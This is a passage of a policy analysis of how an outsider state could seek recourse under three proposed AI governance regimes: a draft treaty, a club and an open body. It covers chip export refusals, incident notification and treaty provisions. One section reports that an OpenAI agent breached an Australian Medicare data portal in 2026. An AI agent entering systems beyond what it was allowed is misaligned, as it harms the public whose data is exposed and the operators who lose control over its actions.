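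| Fiscal | No: only Council members pay | No, unless N helps to fund a developer | Yes, through members' contributions |
| Legal | National courts or general international law, because only parties can use the treaty's process | Claims against companies that cause harm | Members' courts, against companies that do business there |
| Market | Weak: the largest chip suppliers must obey the bar | Customers, investors and insurers | Joint conditions on sales in members' markets |
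| Peer | Weak: parties promise not to impede reasonable measures against non-parties | Rival companies and other signatories | Joint objections by members |
| Public reputation | Mainly over the use of force | When a company breaks a promise | Through joint reports |
| Transparency | Publication at the discretion of the technical body's head | What companies choose to publish | Good about the body, poor about outside developers |
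| Participation | None | By invitation | Membership and a vote |
| Reasons | For force, but not for refused chips | None promised | For the body's own decisions, if its rules require them |
| Review | By the Council, and only for force | By auditors whom the companies hire | Possible for members, but not of outside developers |

Of the three, the treaty gives N the least ability to demand an answer, but it may protect N best, because it would stop the largest training runs in every member state. N would have to weigh that protection against the loss of influence and chips. The club leaves N more ways to respond to harm but does less to prevent it.

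### State N asks for chips

N's two complaints lead to different account holders under each design. Again, most of these answers are inferences.

| Regime and complaint | Who could demand an answer | With what information | By which standard | With what sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty: denial | A court in the exporting state, if its law admits foreign buyers | The refusal, probably without reasons | That state's export law | An order to decide again |
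| Treaty: exposure | A party willing to act for N | Training reports, which the United States and China can see | The treaty's limits on training | Closer monitoring, loss of hardware or sanctions |
| Club: denial | The same kind of court, because the club does not control exports | Published export rules | That state's export law | An order to decide again |
| Club: exposure | Courts, with pressure from customers and investors | Company reports, leaks and the press | Public promises and ordinary duties of care | Damages or lost business |
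| Open body: denial | Nobody, though members can bargain together | The members' register of refusals | None that suppliers have accepted | Loss of minerals or custom |
| Open body: exposure | Regulators in member states | The members' own tests | Members' laws | Exclusion from members' markets |

Suppose a hospital group in N orders 64 H100 chips, costing about $2 million in 2025 prices, to analyse medical scans. Under the draft treaty, a hospital in a member state could use the same chips in a monitored facility. N's hospitals would face a presumption of denial even if they offered the same monitoring.

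The difference is harder to defend when the order is smaller. Scher and colleagues would let people in member states keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, partly because 16 chips would need about two years to reach the banned amount of training. Eight chips would need about four. If the coalition refused eight chips to a hospital in N, it would be treating as dangerous a quantity that it lets people in member states keep unmonitored.

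The coalition could reply that a hostile government might collect hundreds of small orders in one building that the coalition's inspectors could not enter. This is a good reason to refuse a state only if it rejects inspections, so N should offer to accept them before it argues about fairness. A court or panel applying a proportionality test could then compare the ban with inspections, a milder measure.

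N's hospitals might not need to own chips. The draft would let users in non-party states rent computing power in a member's monitored data centre, although Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition could ban this too if necessary. Renting could give the hospitals what they need within weeks, but they would have to send patients' scans abroad and rely on a service that a foreign government could cut off at short notice.

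Under the club, N would have to deal with a single country's export office, with the same difficulties over foreign buyers and security as in the earlier cases. China has had no ruling on its own chip complaint at the World Trade Organization, and N may not even have the standing to file one. An open body could not order anyone to sell N chips, but its members might combine their orders and attract a supplier not covered by the export bar. Scher and colleagues note that China has an emerging chip industry. A coalition that included China would remove that alternative.

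### State N learns of an incident

A 2026 breach in Australia illustrates N's complaint of exposure. In June, an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister disclosed the breach in New York on the day of the Security Council's meeting on AI, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

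Australia had no vote on how OpenAI tested or released its agents, so in this respect it was an outsider. Although it is a close ally of the United States, it waited about three months to learn of the breach. One case is not enough to establish how long companies usually take, but N has little reason to expect faster notice. The delay was itself harmful, because a government cannot secure a system, warn patients or preserve evidence until it knows about a breach.

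The draft treaty might not have prevented an incident like this. It limits the training of new models but would let people keep using existing ones, including agents. Scher and colleagues chose this approach partly because the models of August 2025 did not seem clearly able to advance superintelligence through their use alone. They warned that monitoring would become harder if models improved before a treaty took effect. The draft does not require a party or developer to warn a non-party that an agent has entered its computers.

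The Paris Call's promise to share alerts comes closer to what Australia needed, but it covers only serious incidents, and a developer could have judged a breach with minor direct effects not serious enough to report. An alert sent only to other companies would also have left Australia no better informed. The American-Chinese channel likewise leaves out every third state.

Australia could respond without any of these arrangements. Its government began planning tighter AI rules that it could apply to companies doing business in the country. N could do the same, but its rules would have less effect if it is a small market. An open body would help here, because a developer that ignored N's rules might still comply with identical rules in all the member states.

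The treaty would also expose N to attack by the coalition. The draft assumes that unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence, even though a treaty cannot impose those limits on a state that has not consented. The UN Charter generally prohibits force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The draft relies on a broad view of self-defence that would allow strikes before an attack was imminent, and many international lawyers reject that view. N would therefore have a much stronger legal claim against a military strike than against a refusal to sell chips. It would still have trouble finding a court, and the United States and China could each veto Security Council action.

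### Provisions that would give outsiders recourse

The simplest addition to the draft would be a duty to explain refusals. The draft already requires parties to tell the technical body about a planned chip transfer at least 14 days in advance. If the body intended to refuse a transfer to N, it could send N a short statement of reasons in the first week and consider N's reply in the second. The statement should identify the risk and what N could change to reduce it, but leave out intelligence sources. Another small change would let any affected state, not only a party, raise a concern and receive an explanation within five days. Neither change would guarantee N any chips.

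Older treaties offer a stronger model. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with non-parties in the substances it controls, but allows it if the parties decide that a non-party fully complies with the protocol's controls and has submitted the data to prove it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets parties sell some of the chemicals it covers to a non-party that certifies how it will use them and promises not to pass them on. Scher and colleagues suggest a special arrangement for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the treaty that established them, and it could accept chip inspections in the same way.

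A similar clause could let N buy chips once inspectors had confirmed that it followed the coalition's safety rules. If the coalition wants safety and not membership for its own sake, it should accept a state that follows the rules from outside. It might still object that N would have less reason to join, since Scher and colleagues present access to chips as an incentive for membership. The drawback for N is that it would have to obey rules it had no vote on. Even so, the clause would probably help N's hospitals more than a hearing would.

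N would also need someone independent to decide whether it complied. A review panel open to non-members could examine refusals and recommend sales. Its power would depend heavily on the rule for overruling it. Suppose the Council's two members would each oppose half of the panel's recommendations, independently of each other. A quarter of the recommendations would survive if either member could veto them (0.5 × 0.5), compared with three-quarters if both had to agree to overrule the panel (1 − 0.5 × 0.5). The advantage of requiring both to agree shrinks as their views converge, and disappears if they always agree. The Security Council's Ombudsperson procedure is a partial precedent for this requirement.

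An observer seat would help more with exposure than with denial, because an observer can learn of a danger before anyone is harmed. The coalition is very unlikely to admit every outsider to discussions of secret intelligence, but it could offer one seat to a representative chosen by all non-members, with access to the agenda, proposed changes to the training limits and reports of past incidents. The draft gives ordinary parties no right to attend the Council's discussions, so the Council would probably resist giving outsiders one. N should insist that the observer may publish a dissent, so that the seat does not simply lend the decisions legitimacy.

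Benefits that outside states could enforce themselves would protect them better. The Vienna Convention allows a treaty to give rights to non-parties, and a duty to report incidents would suit this well. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted a few months after the Chernobyl disaster, requires parties to notify states that an accident may physically affect, and its wording does not limit this duty to other parties. An AI treaty could likewise require the state where a developer is based to warn any government whose systems the developer's agent had entered, within a fixed number of days. To make this warning a right, the treaty would have to say so clearly and give that government a tribunal in which to claim it.

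Contracts could give outsiders some protection without a treaty. Hospitals in N that rented computing power under a contract with an arbitration clause could claim damages if the provider cut them off without cause. More than 170 states are parties to a 1958 convention on enforcing foreign arbitration awards. But the provider would probably insist on a term releasing it whenever its government banned the service, so the contract would not protect the hospitals against a cutoff that the coalition required.

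Developers could pay into a fund that compensates victims for harm that has already happened. Its rules would have to cover victims everywhere. The main international fund for oil spills pays only for damage in states that have joined it, and an AI fund on that model would pay N's residents nothing.

N could also use its vote in the United Nations General Assembly, which can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. The Assembly did this on climate change after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a small island state. N could seek a similar opinion on whether states must prevent serious harm from AI systems developed on their territory and warn those in danger. The court could answer without the consent of the United States or China. The opinion would not be binding, but N could cite it in national courts and in negotiations over the framework that Guterres has proposed.

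American opposition to global governance is a bigger obstacle to some of these proposals than to others. A review panel with power over chip exports would need the kind of international authority that Kratsios rejected. A national export office could choose on its own to give foreign buyers reasons for its decisions, and a developer could promise to notify the victims of an incident without any new institution. N is more likely to get these two measures soon, and the Medicare breach gives even close US allies a reason to ask for incident notification.
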